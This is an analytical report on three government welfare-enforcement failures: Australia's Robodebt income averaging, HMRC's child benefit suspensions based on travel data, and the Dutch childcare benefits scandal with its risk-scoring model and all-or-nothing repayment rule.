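The government announced the scheme in its May 2015 budget as part of a package that it expected to save $1.7 billion over five years. The proposal that went to cabinet projected $1.1 billion from 866,857 reviews of possible overpayments made between 2010 and 2013. The reviews therefore had to bring in an average of about $1,270 each, including those that found no debt.

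At the old rate of 20,000 a year, the reviews would have taken 43 years. The savings were impossible without removing most of the officers' work, and the Royal Commission found that moving the process online was critical to achieving them. The evidence of a financial motive is stronger here than for Chicago's 2.9-second rule, because the same proposal included both the savings estimate and the removal of the check.

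The estimate also assumed that a lot of money was left to find. Officers had already reviewed the roughly 20,000 most suspicious files for each of those years, and the Royal Commission thought they had probably recovered most of the money. If so, further reviews would reach many more people but find few large overpayments.

The government nevertheless kept adding to the target. In late 2015 it extended the scheme to two more financial years. During the 2016 election campaign it promised a welfare crackdown worth about $2 billion, including $661 million from more income matching and $527 million from matching non-wage income, according to The Conversation's *Coalition squeezes welfare lemon again*. The December 2016 mid-year budget update booked $2.1 billion from welfare compliance measures, according to ACOSS's *Summary of new major MYEFO 2016-17 measures affecting low income households*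 (2016). This was probably the final version of the election promise, so adding the two amounts would count the same savings twice.

The December update also extended the scheme to three more years, ending with 2017–18. That year had not begun, so the government was counting on money from reporting errors that had not yet occurred.

Human Services increased the number of letters to match. The last stage of its limited release in 2016 involved about 1,000 people. After the full launch in September, it sent 20,000 letters a week, the number of files its officers used to review in a year. At that rate, 866,857 cases would take about 43 weeks.

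Managers measured success by the number of reviews and the savings, according to the report extracts that Self Employed Australia published. In 2016 the managers told the minister that the scheme was a resounding success and did not mention the problems their staff were reporting. The review count was especially misleading because a review that got no reply took the least work and still produced a debt.

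The scheme had mostly affected young people on unemployment and youth payments, but pensioners were next. Budget tables published in early 2017 included an assumed $1.1 billion cut in age pension spending by 2019–20, mainly from compliance measures that included more data matching. The Illawarra Mercury's *Pensioners and disabled next in line in Centrelink robo-debt campaign* reports that the government planned to cover more than 2.5 million age pensioners and about 800,000 people on disability pensions.

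By August 2018 Human Services was also testing income reviews on people it had classed as vulnerable or who lived in remote areas. It said it had carefully considered how to work with them, but it would not tell NITV how many people were involved or how it had chosen them, according to *Concerns as 'vulnerable' welfare recipients targeted by Centrelink robodebt* (2018). The Royal Commission later recommended that the agency document which groups it intends to exclude from a compliance scheme, so that computer specifications reflect the exclusion.

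### How the legal warning disappeared

A separate department, Social Services, was responsible for benefit policy. In late 2014 its lawyers warned that averaging might not comply with the law, which required the government to use a person's actual fortnightly income. Its policy staff added that a debt calculated by averaging might be wrong.

The warning reached ministers in a February 2015 briefing paper, which stated that the scheme would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, the social services minister, approved further work on that basis. But by 3 March the draft cabinet proposal stated that no new law was necessary. It did not mention averaging and said the department would not change how it assessed income. The cabinet's expenditure committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

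To make the debts lawful, parliament would have had to change the rules for benefits that people had received and spent years earlier, and the Royal Commission expected that such a bill would have met strong opposition. Leaving averaging out of the proposal avoided that opposition, and it meant that the approving body did not know about the most important change.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission later examined how Social Services came to drop its objection. Its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told two Social Services officials that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew averaging would be central to it. He said he wrote the changes to the proposal that gave this impression.

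### Why the Ombudsman and the tribunal did not stop it

News reports in December 2016 and January 2017 described people who had received plainly wrong debts, some of whom first heard of them from debt collectors. There was also a report of a young man's suicide. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, opened an inquiry in January.

Social Services obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that Human Services could use averaging "as a last resort" if a recipient had been given a chance to provide details of her income and had not done so. The lawyer cited no legislation or court ruling in support. Social Services sent this opinion to the Ombudsman and withheld the one from 2014.

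The Ombudsman asked for the earlier advice and eventually received it. Officials said that Human Services had since changed its plan to let recipients correct the tax data, and that this had resolved the legal problem. This was untrue, because the plan had always let recipients correct the data. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson of Social Services intentionally misled the Ombudsman by leaving out the 2014 advice and by giving the false explanation.

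The Ombudsman still had enough information to ask harder questions. By then the office had two contradictory opinions and a weak explanation for the difference, but it decided not to challenge the legality of averaging in its report. LSJ, an Australian law journal, notes that the Royal Commission also blamed flaws in the Ombudsman's own processes.

The Ombudsman's April 2017 report criticised many technical problems but concluded that the scheme raised accurate debts based on the information available. In the example above, $5,525 is an accurate calculation from an annual total of $26,000, so checking whether the computer follows its rules would not reveal that the rule itself is wrong. Ministers later cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

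A member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against debts, had ruled the method unlawful on 8 March 2017, a month before the Ombudsman reported. Other members also set aside debts based on averaged income. Human Services recalculated the debt for each person who won, but it kept averaging everyone else's income. It should have referred the rulings to Social Services to consider an appeal, which would have tested the legal question at a higher level. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn of them.

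Winning an appeal therefore helped one person at a time. To appeal, a recipient had to work out what had gone wrong from a debt notice that did not explain the calculation. Under those conditions, an operator will have to answer for few of its wrongful decisions. In the earlier model, loose enforcement benefits the operator most when this is the case.

In August 2018 the departments received another warning, a draft advice from the law firm Clayton Utz that said averaging was not permissible. Social Services had asked for the advice after a tribunal ruling and an article by Terry Carney, a former tribunal member, criticised averaging. It never had the draft finalised and did not act on it. When the Ombudsman raised the question of legality again that year, Human Services said averaging used the best available evidence and persuaded the office to leave the issue out of its next report.

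The departments argued that averaging was a last resort. But Human Services resorted to it much sooner than it needed to, because it had saved work by no longer asking employers when recipients didn't reply. The argument still has some merit, since some recipients did owe money and an agency can't let people keep overpayments simply by ignoring its letters.

### What was unlawful from the start and what changed later

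Human Services paused the online scheme in January 2017 to make improvements, and added a manual check. Services Australia, the department's successor, lists the later versions as "Employment Income Confirmation" and "Check and Update Past Income". Whiteford found that these versions had technical refinements but kept averaging and the reversed burden of proof.

Many of the early problems were faults. For example, the computer could count the same wages twice if an employer's name differed between the two sets of records. A repair can fix such errors, or a manual check can catch them. Averaging, however, was a setting that worked as the department intended.

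| Part of the scheme | At the start | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a debt | Averaged income was enough | None until November 2019 |
| Who had to prove the facts | The recipient | None in the renamed versions |
| Volume | Pilots and limited releases | 20,000 notices a week from September 2016 |
| Years covered | 2010–11 to 2012–13 | Extended in stages to 2017–18 |
| Manual check | Little or none in the online version | Added in early 2017 |
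| Time limit for recovering debts | Six years | Abolished by a 2016 law |

The features in the first two rows made the scheme unlawful, and both were there from the start. The law required the government to prove that a debt existed, and an income average could not prove that. The penalty similarly required proof that the person had failed to report a change in income, which was also missing. The other rows show later changes, which did not make the debts unlawful but exposed far more people to them by increasing the volume and covering more years.

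The whole scheme was a retuning of the system that existed before 2015. The government kept the existing data match and removed the check that made it safe to use, much as British officials later dropped a payroll check from a review of child benefit. In 2017, ministers maintained that the system had not changed.

The decision to continue in 2017 affected more people than the original launch. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) cites a Royal Commission exhibit showing 220,439 reviews before 2017, 681,292 under the first renamed version and 247,459 under the second. About four in five reviews therefore took place after the unfairness had become public.

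### The court result and the refunds

Two recipients finally made the government address whether averaging was lawful by going to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, brought by a recipient named Masterton, government lawyers advised that no law allowed Human Services to treat an average as her actual income. The department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling, but it also agreed to seek advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. The Solicitor-General advised in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt unless other evidence showed a steady income over the same dates.

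The government settled the second case, Amato, in November 2019. As part of the settlement, the court declared that averaged income information could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. Shortly before the settlement, the minister had announced that the department would stop raising debts on that basis alone.

In 2020 the government promised to refund every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. The Royal Commission puts the refunds at $746 million, paid to about 381,000 people, and the total debts written off at $1.751 billion. The Senate committee's estimate of all the debts raised is almost the same as the write-off total, which suggests that the write-off total includes the refunded debts.

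These totals do not show how many cases were false positives. The government cancelled the debts because it had no lawful proof of them, but some of these people had probably been overpaid. Nobody knows how many, because finding out would have meant collecting the payslips that the scheme had not used.

A class action settlement in November 2020 added $112 million in compensation, including legal costs. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* says that 54 percent of recipients got less than $300 and a quarter got less than $50. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million to settle a renewed claim that drew on evidence from the Royal Commission.

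The scheme also lost money. In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, a minister quoted the Royal Commission's estimates that running the scheme and winding it back cost $971 million, and that the net cost was $565 million. The savings were therefore about $406 million, well under half of the $1.1 billion that cabinet had expected from the first three years of data alone.

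### The corruption findings

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of its report. The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate, reasoning that the Royal Commission had already fully examined their conduct, as Curtis reported in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*. It opened an investigation in April 2025 and published its findings in March 2026.

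The inquiry found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four, including Morrison. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the inquiry attributed Morrison's failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. Both had made important admissions during its investigation, but a criminal court can't use those admissions against them, and the remaining evidence left room for reasonable doubt. The Commission also made no recommendations, because the government had already made the relevant changes to budget procedures and to how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*, all the investigations that the sealed chapter called for are now complete.

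The two inquiries disagree about what officials believed in 2015. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed the scheme no longer needed a change in the law. The anti-corruption commission thought colleagues might have persuaded Withnell by late February that no change was needed, and it was not satisfied that he meant to mislead the cabinet committee. On that view, he deceived the other department about averaging but may have believed that averaging was legal. The documents show that the government needed the savings and that officials hid the method, but they do not establish how many of those officials knew it was unlawful.

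## British child benefit: a check dropped between trial and rollout

Between August and October 2025, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), suspended child benefit for 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested that they had left the country. Most were still entitled to it. HMRC had trialled the scheme the year before with a check that cleared some eligible claimants in advance, but dropped the check before expanding the scheme. Unlike Robodebt, the scheme had a sound legal basis, and HMRC considered its trial a success.

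The fullest account is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament.

### How HMRC used travel records

About 6.9 million families receive child benefit. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but a parent who claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16. A family can therefore move abroad and keep receiving the money for years.

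The Home Office compared the passenger details that airlines send before each flight with HMRC's records, and returned the names of claimants who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. But the details show who planned to fly, so a family that cancels at the last minute can look as if it left. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. A family that flew out and came home by ferry could also seem never to have returned. The Home Office warned HMRC that it could use the data to start an enquiry but not to establish where anyone lived.

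HMRC suspended the benefit as soon as it opened an enquiry, and wrote to the claimant asking for proof of residence. If the claimant did not reply, HMRC ended the benefit. HMRC says its staff, not a computer, made each of these decisions.

### The 2024 pilot

In the pilot, from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got back 4,262 matches. Before contacting anyone, experienced staff searched payroll records for signs that each claimant was still working in Britain. This took some judgement, since a pension or a job with an international employer can look like ordinary UK employment. The payroll check removed 12 percent of the matches, and other checks, such as whether the claimant had died, removed another 2 percent.

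HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and found 61 percent of them ineligible, compared with 50 percent in its other child benefit enquiries. In November 2025 HMRC was still giving Parliament a higher figure, saying that nearly three-quarters of the pilot enquiries had found a problem, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025). The Detail reports that claimants later overturned about 14 percent of the pilot's findings of ineligibility, which roughly accounts for the drop to 61 percent.

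HMRC estimated from the pilot that the full scheme, together with some smaller compliance work, would prevent £14 of fraud and error for every £1 it cost. The government usually expects at least £3. The Debt and Fraud Information Sharing Review Board, a cross-government panel that reviews data sharing, recommended wider use based on these results.

Even in the pilot, 39 percent of the people whose payments HMRC stopped were entitled to them. HMRC thought the high rate of ineligible claims justified suspending payments immediately, but it had measured that rate among claimants who had already been through the payroll check.

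### Three changes before the rollout

HMRC had planned to run the expanded scheme with staff experienced in checking tax credit claims, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. HMRC considered the payroll check too complicated for the temporary staff and moved it to the end of the enquiry, after the payment had stopped.

HMRC also replaced the letter for people who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area. The new form had 73 questions on 14 pages, up from 14 questions on five pages in the pilot. HMRC wanted the extra information because some claimants who move to Europe can keep their benefit under the Brexit withdrawal agreement. But it sent the form to everyone who had travelled to those countries, whatever their nationality, without testing it first. HMRC believes that most claimants in the rollout received the long version.

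The third change was an accident, so only the changes to the payroll check and the letter count as retuning. The pilot searched 12 months of travel data, but the rollout searched five years, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. The share of records that produced a match stayed about the same, so the match rate did not reveal the difference. The longer search created more opportunities for a cancelled trip or an unrecorded return to look like a long absence, and made HMRC more likely to question parents about absences that ended before their child was born.

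### What the board did not know

At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed to move the check and lengthen the letter, but they told no one on the board. HMRC asked the board in June to approve wider use, and final approval came in July. The board therefore judged the scheme by results from a process HMRC had already decided to change.

No rule required HMRC to report the changes. The board's remit covers the sharing of data, and HMRC regarded the payroll check as an internal matter that arose after the Home Office had shared the data. During the pilot, a code of practice required HMRC to report variations, including any that might lead to suspended payments, but this duty did not cover changes made for the rollout. The board told the auditors it would expect to hear about major changes like these. It has since begun asking agencies once a year to declare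 any variations.

HMRC's own managers provided little safeguard either. An internal audit in December 2025 found that no single senior official was responsible for the scheme and that nobody had formally assessed the risks of the changes. HMRC had expected eligible claimants to face only a "small additional administrational burden".

### What the auditors' comparison shows

The National Audit Office compared the two stages using HMRC's figures as of April 2026. The last two rows below follow from its counts.

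| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by payroll records | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Still undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Share of suspensions that hit eligible claimants | 39% | 59% |

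The share of cases confirmed as ineligible fell from 54 to 38 percent, but dropping the check before payments stopped would not by itself have caused this, because both percentages include the people whom payroll records cleared. An employed claimant counts as one eligible match whether HMRC clears her before or after stopping her payments.

HMRC attributes the fall to its decision, once problems emerged, to let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The auditors agree that this probably made eligibility easier to establish. The restored payroll check was also less rigorous than the original and tended to favour claimants, but it can't explain the whole fall. Even if all the extra claimants it cleared, compared with the pilot's rate, had been ineligible, the rollout's figure would rise only to about 48 percent. The five-year search probably contributed too, but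 nobody has measured by how much. The longer letter should have raised the figure, because some eligible people would have given up on it.

The dropped check had a much larger effect on whose payments HMRC stopped. If HMRC had cleared those 5,327 claimants first, it would have suspended 18,467 payments, 48 percent of them to people it later confirmed as eligible. The actual figure was 59 percent. The missing check therefore accounts for a little over half of the 20-point rise since the pilot, and other differences between the two stages account for the rest.

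This split is approximate. The original check might have cleared fewer people than the lenient version, but some employed claimants may have proved their eligibility before HMRC checked their payroll records. Tomlinson (2026), a Treasury minister, acknowledged in *Child Benefit* that HMRC could not fully separate the claimants cleared by payroll records from those who had supplied evidence.

When the National Audit Office announced its report, it said that over 8,000 eligible claimants had their payments suspended without warning. This figure seems to leave out the 5,327 claimants whose payments HMRC had also stopped before payroll records cleared them. Including them brings the total to about 14,000.

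The true number could be higher still, because HMRC found some claimants ineligible on the basis that they did not reply. In January 2026, PublicTechnology reported that HMRC had about 5,600 open cases in which the claimant had not responded, and that it deemed these people to have left the country. A failure to reply is reasonable evidence of emigration, but someone who has moved across town would also miss a letter sent to their old address.

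By the earlier formula for a neutral threshold, immediate suspension at the pilot's 61 percent was reasonable if a wrongful suspension was at most about 1.5 times as bad as continuing to pay an ineligible claimant during the enquiry. At 38 percent, it was reasonable only if a wrongful suspension was at most about 0.6 times as bad. That assumption is hard to defend, because HMRC can try to recover an overpayment later, while a family that suddenly loses income may have bills due that week.

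### Northern Ireland

Residents of Northern Ireland often fly from Belfast and return through Dublin, then cross the land border without any record. The Home Office data could therefore show them leaving the UK and never coming back. In a letter to Parliament, HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), reported that 744 of the 826 claimants investigated there were eligible. That is 90 percent, compared with about 60 percent elsewhere. The group was so small that leaving it out would raise the national share found ineligible by only about one percentage point.

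Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told Parliament that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, which may have been too few to reveal the problem. This explanation is not very convincing, because if nine in ten of those claimants were also eligible, 140 cases would have been plenty to reveal it to anyone who looked at them separately.

### Was it staffing or savings?

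HMRC and the Treasury have given two explanations for dropping the check. In *Child Benefit* (2025), HM Treasury told Parliament that HMRC had left it out "in order to streamline the process", and Tomlinson repeated this in January 2026. HMRC later told the auditors that the main reason was staffing. Both explanations could be true, since skipping a step that the available staff could not perform would also make the process faster. But the shortage of skills may have been less of an obstacle than HMRC thought, because once the scheme was in trouble, HMRC trained the new staff to do a simplified payroll check within a few weeks.

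HMRC had also projected gross savings of £366 million over five years, including £128 million in the first year from 20,475 ineligible claims. The Treasury had already funded 180 extra staff for the work. About 38,500 matches remained in the rollout after the other upfront checks. At the pilot's rate, these would have yielded about 20,600 ineligible claims, almost exactly the number HMRC needed. Waiting for experienced staff would have made that total harder to reach within the year.

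However, no published document shows that anyone dropped the check to increase savings, and dropping it was a poor way to do that. If HMRC suspends an eligible claimant's payments, it has to repay her once she proves her case, so it saves money only if she fails to respond. The staffing explanation is therefore more plausible than a plan to take money from eligible families, although the savings forecast may have made HMRC less willing to delay.

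HMRC put the savings from the first rollout at £60 million, or about £6,300 for each ineligible claim. That is close to the amount per claim it had assumed, so savings fell short because HMRC found fewer ineligible claims than expected. At 2026–27 rates, £6,300 is more than four years of benefit for one child, so much of the saving is presumably future payments that HMRC expects it would otherwise have made.

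### How HMRC repaired the scheme

HMRC opened only a few hundred enquiries a week until mid-September 2025, and several thousand a week after that. It tracked ineligible claims and losses prevented but had no direct measure of how claimants were faring. Complaints about child benefit checks did not rise, but telephone calls increased from about 400 in the week of 22 September to more than 3,200 in the week of 27 October.

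HMRC recognised the problem around mid-October, as the calls increased and journalists and members of Parliament began asking questions. It did not stop at once, and the week beginning 20 October was its busiest, with 5,240 new enquiries.

On 29 October HMRC decided to restore the payroll check, and by mid-November it had applied the check to all open cases and automatically reinstated 5,327 payments. It apologised, gave claimants four more weeks to respond and offered compensation for financial loss or distress. By the end of December it had resolved the cases of 93 percent of the claimants it would eventually confirm as eligible, leaving roughly 1,000 still waiting. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63.

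HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with a limit of 50 new enquiries a week, which it raised to 100 in late April. It now checks payroll records first and gives claimants at least a month to reply before suspending payments. The Home Office has added ferry and Channel Tunnel records. HMRC excludes Northern Ireland residents who travelled to Ireland and cases in which the child was born after the absence. The payroll check still doesn't help parents who are self-employed or out of work.

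By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process, so it must have been opening well over 100 a week by the summer. It had closed about 650 of them and found almost half of those claimants ineligible. Marks compares this favourably with the first rollout, in which 39 percent were ineligible according to his updated figures. But the new enquiries exclude people already cleared by payroll records. If those people are also excluded from the first rollout, its rate rises to about 50 percent, so the early results do not show that the other changes have improved the selection. The new rate may still change considerably, because in the first rollout HMRC confirmed most eligible claimants well before it decided the ineligible cases.

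Marks also expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million announced in the 2024 budget. To make up some of the difference, HMRC and the Home Office are considering extending the period of travel data they search, which was changed by accident in 2025. This time HMRC has given its reason in advance and promised not to open enquiries into absences that ended before the claimant's award began.

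## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: selection, proof and repayment

HMRC paid eligible families what it owed them once they proved their case, but Dutch parents who could not prove every detail of a claim often had to repay a whole year of childcare allowance, which they had already spent on childcare. Three settings together produced this result: whom the tax authority selected for checks, what proof it demanded, and how much it reclaimed when the proof fell short.

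### How a missing €100 could cost €10,000

The allowance dates from 2005 and covers part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) puts the government's share at 33.3 percent for high-income families and up to 96 percent for low-income families. Parents pay the rest, known as the personal contribution.

The operator here, the Benefits department of the Tax and Customs Administration, pays the allowance in advance and settles the final amount later, so parents whose income rises or who use less childcare than planned have to repay some of it. Until 2011 the department could check claims only after paying them, sometimes five years after, according to the House of Representatives' parliamentary inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020).

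From 2009, the department set a parent's allowance for the whole year at zero if she had not paid her full personal contribution. It later did the same for administrative errors such as a missing signature. This became known as the "all or nothing" approach.

Suppose a year of childcare costs €11,000, of which the allowance covers €10,000 and the mother should pay €1,000. She pays only €900.

| Rule | Allowance she keeps | Amount she repays |
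|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | €0 | €10,000 |
| Cut the allowance by the missing share of her contribution (10%) | €9,000 | €1,000 |
| Reclaim only the missing contribution | €9,900 | €100 |
| Pay the allowance in proportion to the childcare costs paid | €9,909 | €91 |

Marseille, a law professor, used similar figures when he testified to the inquiry, and said he was convinced the courts would have accepted the 10 percent cut.

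The poorest parents had the most to lose because the benefit covered the largest share of their childcare costs. For the same mistake on €11,000 of childcare, a family reimbursed at 96 percent would owe €10,560, while a family reimbursed at 33.3 percent would owe about €3,660.

A large debt could also lead to harsher collection. Amnesty International reports that if officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and she owed more than €3,000, the department automatically treated her as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence. She then could not get a personal repayment plan and had to pay in 24 equal monthly instalments, about €417 each on a debt of €10,000. If she could not pay, the department could seize her car or force the sale of her home. Under the other three rules in the table, her debt would have stayed far below €3,000.

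### How the model chose applications to check

In 2013 the department began using a risk classification model to decide which applications its staff should check. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), explains how the model worked.

Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications to produce a scorecard, which assigned points to several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and its childcare. Each month the model used the scorecard to give every new application, and every change to an existing one, a risk score between 0 and 1. Applications scored higher if they more closely resembled earlier incorrect ones.

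The department approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official, who could delay the payment and ask the parent for documents. The official could not see which indicators had produced the score.

The data protection authority heard two accounts of the cut-off. According to one, officials received the 100 highest-scoring applications each month. According to the other, they in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring ones below it. If the first account is right, the model selected only about 1,200 applications a year, too few to explain most of a scandal that affected tens of thousands of parents. Under the second, the number had no upper limit, and the effective threshold depended partly on how many officials were available.

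Staff retrained the model with new examples, and the resulting scorecards listed the indicators and their points. The data protection authority obtained eight of these scorecards, covering March 2016 to April 2019. Retraining regularly added and removed indicators, so the kinds of parents selected could change without anyone making a policy decision. Amnesty International calls the model a black box with a self-learning algorithm that could change independently of its programmers. That fairly describes what the officials handling cases saw, but it makes the process sound more mysterious than it was.

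### How the department used nationality

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The model treated Dutch citizens with a second nationality as Dutch. The May 2018 scorecard gave one answer 8 points and the other minus 1. The department's director said that not being a citizen raised the score but could not by itself produce a high score.

The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. This is unconvincing, because asking whether someone is a Dutch citizen sorts people by nationality.

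Foreigners can claim the allowance only if they live in the country lawfully, so the department had a reason to look at immigration status. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that using citizenship was unlawful, because a less intrusive method was available, and discriminatory, because the distinction was disproportionate to its purpose.

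The tax authority says it used the citizenship indicator from 2013, though the surviving records confirm this only from March 2016. It removed the indicator in October 2018 because retraining had shown that it no longer helped predict errors. The authority's explanation was that public information and a better application form had reduced the number of incorrect applications. If that is right, the indicator had probably been picking up people who misunderstood the rules more than people who were cheating.

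Besides citizenship, the model used another indicator related to nationality, the age of an applicant's citizen service number. An adult with a recently issued number may well be an immigrant. A 2022 letter to the Tweede Kamer (House of Representatives) drew attention to this indicator, which the government had not explicitly discussed in its earlier letters about the model. An analysis sent with the 2022 letter found that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those the model selected for manual review.

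The government told the Tweede Kamer in 2021 that the pattern became visible only in a larger group of high-scoring applications, so an official working through one file at a time could hardly have noticed it. Staff looked at such a group in November 2019, after an advisory committee asked them to.

Staff also used nationality outside the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, according to Amnesty International.

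### A business case that had to pay for itself

In the spring of 2013, Dutch media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. The case had nothing to do with childcare, but it led politicians to demand tougher action on all benefits.

On 28 May a senior official at the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment, which was responsible for childcare policy, urged the head of the tax authority, Peter Veld, to monitor benefits more closely. The ministry suggested a business case in which "extra money is generated for the allowance component". By the end of the summer the Ministry of Finance had prepared one. The Benefits department would receive €25 million a year for extra checks, and had to recoup that amount each year by reducing incorrect payments. €16.5 million of the funding came from the childcare budget. The House of Representatives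 inquiry found that managers ran the department on this basis until 2019.

The sum was small for a department that paid out about €12 billion a year in benefits, according to government answers to the Tweede Kamer, but it influenced how the department used its staff. In late 2018 managers moved people from handling parents' objections to carrying out checks, so that the department could fulfil the business case. This made the department slower to correct its own mistakes. In December a new director, Agaath Cleyndert, had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks on her second day in the job.

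The money probably also lowered the effective threshold for a check, even if nobody changed the cut-off of 0.8. It paid for 100 full-time posts from April 2014, when the department set up new monitoring teams. The extra staff could work further down the list of scores.

Amnesty International somewhat overstates the problem when it argues that the business case created an incentive to seize as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct. The requirement was to break even, and the inquiry describes no reward for doing better than that. Gerard Blankestijn, who ran the department at the time, also testified that the savings came from regular work, such as stopping applications from people who had no entitlement. To the extent that repayments counted toward the target, though, demanding full repayment made it much easier to reach. Recovering €25 million would take 25,000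 repayments of €1,000, but only 2,500 of €10,000.

Veld told the inquiry that he preferred to fund additional tasks by raising more revenue through monitoring rather than by dismissing employees. This gave the tax authority an interest in how much money monitoring brought in, even though it did not profit from it.

The government defended business cases to the Tweede Kamer as cost-benefit analyses that help it spend public money effectively. Frans Weekers, the state secretary for finance in 2013, testified that a business case was fine unless managers treated it as a target, which would make it a perverse incentive. The postponed objections suggest that managers did treat it as a target. An official advisory committee led by J.P.H. Donner called the business case an entirely inappropriate incentive.

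### From serious doubt to reasonable doubt

On the same day the ministry asked for a business case, Veld set up an anti-fraud management team. In August 2013 this team created the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), a group of investigators who pursued people suspected of organising fraud, such as the owners of childminding agencies. CAF could not stop benefits itself, but the Benefits department often responded to its findings by stopping payments to all of an agency's clients. Each parent then had to send in many documents to show she was entitled to the money.

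Hans Blokpoel, the senior tax official in charge of CAF, assumed that 80 percent of the clients in its cases were "bad" and 20 percent "good". He later told the House of Representatives inquiry that he had no particular evidence for these figures. Even if the figures were right, stopping every client's payments would be reasonable under the earlier formula for a neutral threshold only if wrongly stopping one family's payments was at most four times as bad as continuing to pay one fraudster. That is hard to accept when the family may have to repay several years of allowance because it lacks one document.

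In February 2014 the management team accepted this approach. It also decided that officials could stop a benefit on reasonable doubt, where they had previously needed serious doubt. This is the clearest documented case of a lowered threshold in the scandal. Blankestijn explained that employees were under great pressure to tackle fraud, which he believed was very widespread. He did not mention the savings target in this explanation.

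The department had already made proof harder to supply in 2013, when its managers introduced intensive checks with zero tolerance for mistakes and stopped sending reminders. As in Robodebt, the burden of proof fell on the recipient.

A separate project in 2014 used parents' paperwork to force poor-quality childminding agencies out of business. Officials knew before they started that about 80 percent of agencies had no timesheets, so a missing timesheet was very weak evidence of fraud.

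The best-known CAF investigation, CAF 11, concerned a childminding agency called Dadim. On 10 April 2014 the department decided to stop payments to about 302 parents. Investigators did not visit the agency to check its records until late May. After consulting prosecutors, they concluded that there was no evidence of fraud at the agency, but the department continued to pursue the parents.

The tax authority told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that CAF used the risk model only to see whether a suspected case involved many high-scoring applications, not to pick its cases.

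### Who decided on full repayment

The all-or-nothing approach was older than both CAF and the business case. In 2009 the department asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, what to do about parents who had paid no personal contribution. He recommended lowering the allowance and judging each case on its merits, but said the strict approach was "arguable". The department chose the strict approach because it believed it was dealing with fraud. It asked the courts to confirm this choice without first putting it to ministers. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, confirmed it.

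Politicians came close to softening the rule in 2012. On 17 December officials proposed that parents in a large case involving the agency De Appelbloesem should pay only their missing contributions, and Weekers agreed. Two days later the Council of State again upheld full repayment. His officials then advised him that the law left no alternative, and he reversed his decision.

In late 2014 the tax authority proposed to reclaim only the missing contribution. Officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment did not want to change the rule, and neither ministry's political leaders pursued the proposal. The rule stayed in force until 2019, when the Council of State changed its interpretation of the law and the government introduced proportionate repayment from 25 December.

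| Setting | Who set it | Main changes | Was the change public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to check | The Benefits department, with CAF supplying group cases | Risk model from 2013; citizenship indicator removed in October 2018 | Weekers announced more checks in 2013, but the indicators remained hidden for years |
| What proof to demand | The department's managers and the anti-fraud management team | Stricter checks in 2013; reasonable doubt from February 2014 | No; Weekers and his successor testified that they did not know how the department treated parents |
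| How much to reclaim | The department, with the approval of the courts | Full repayment from 2009; proportionate repayment from December 2019 | Not announced when chosen, but court rulings and a 2011 letter to parliament revealed it |

In July 2017 the tax authority told the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the department's director acknowledged that this answer was incorrect or incomplete. Nextens reports that the regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said the tax authority had misled his staff several times. According to Computable, the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

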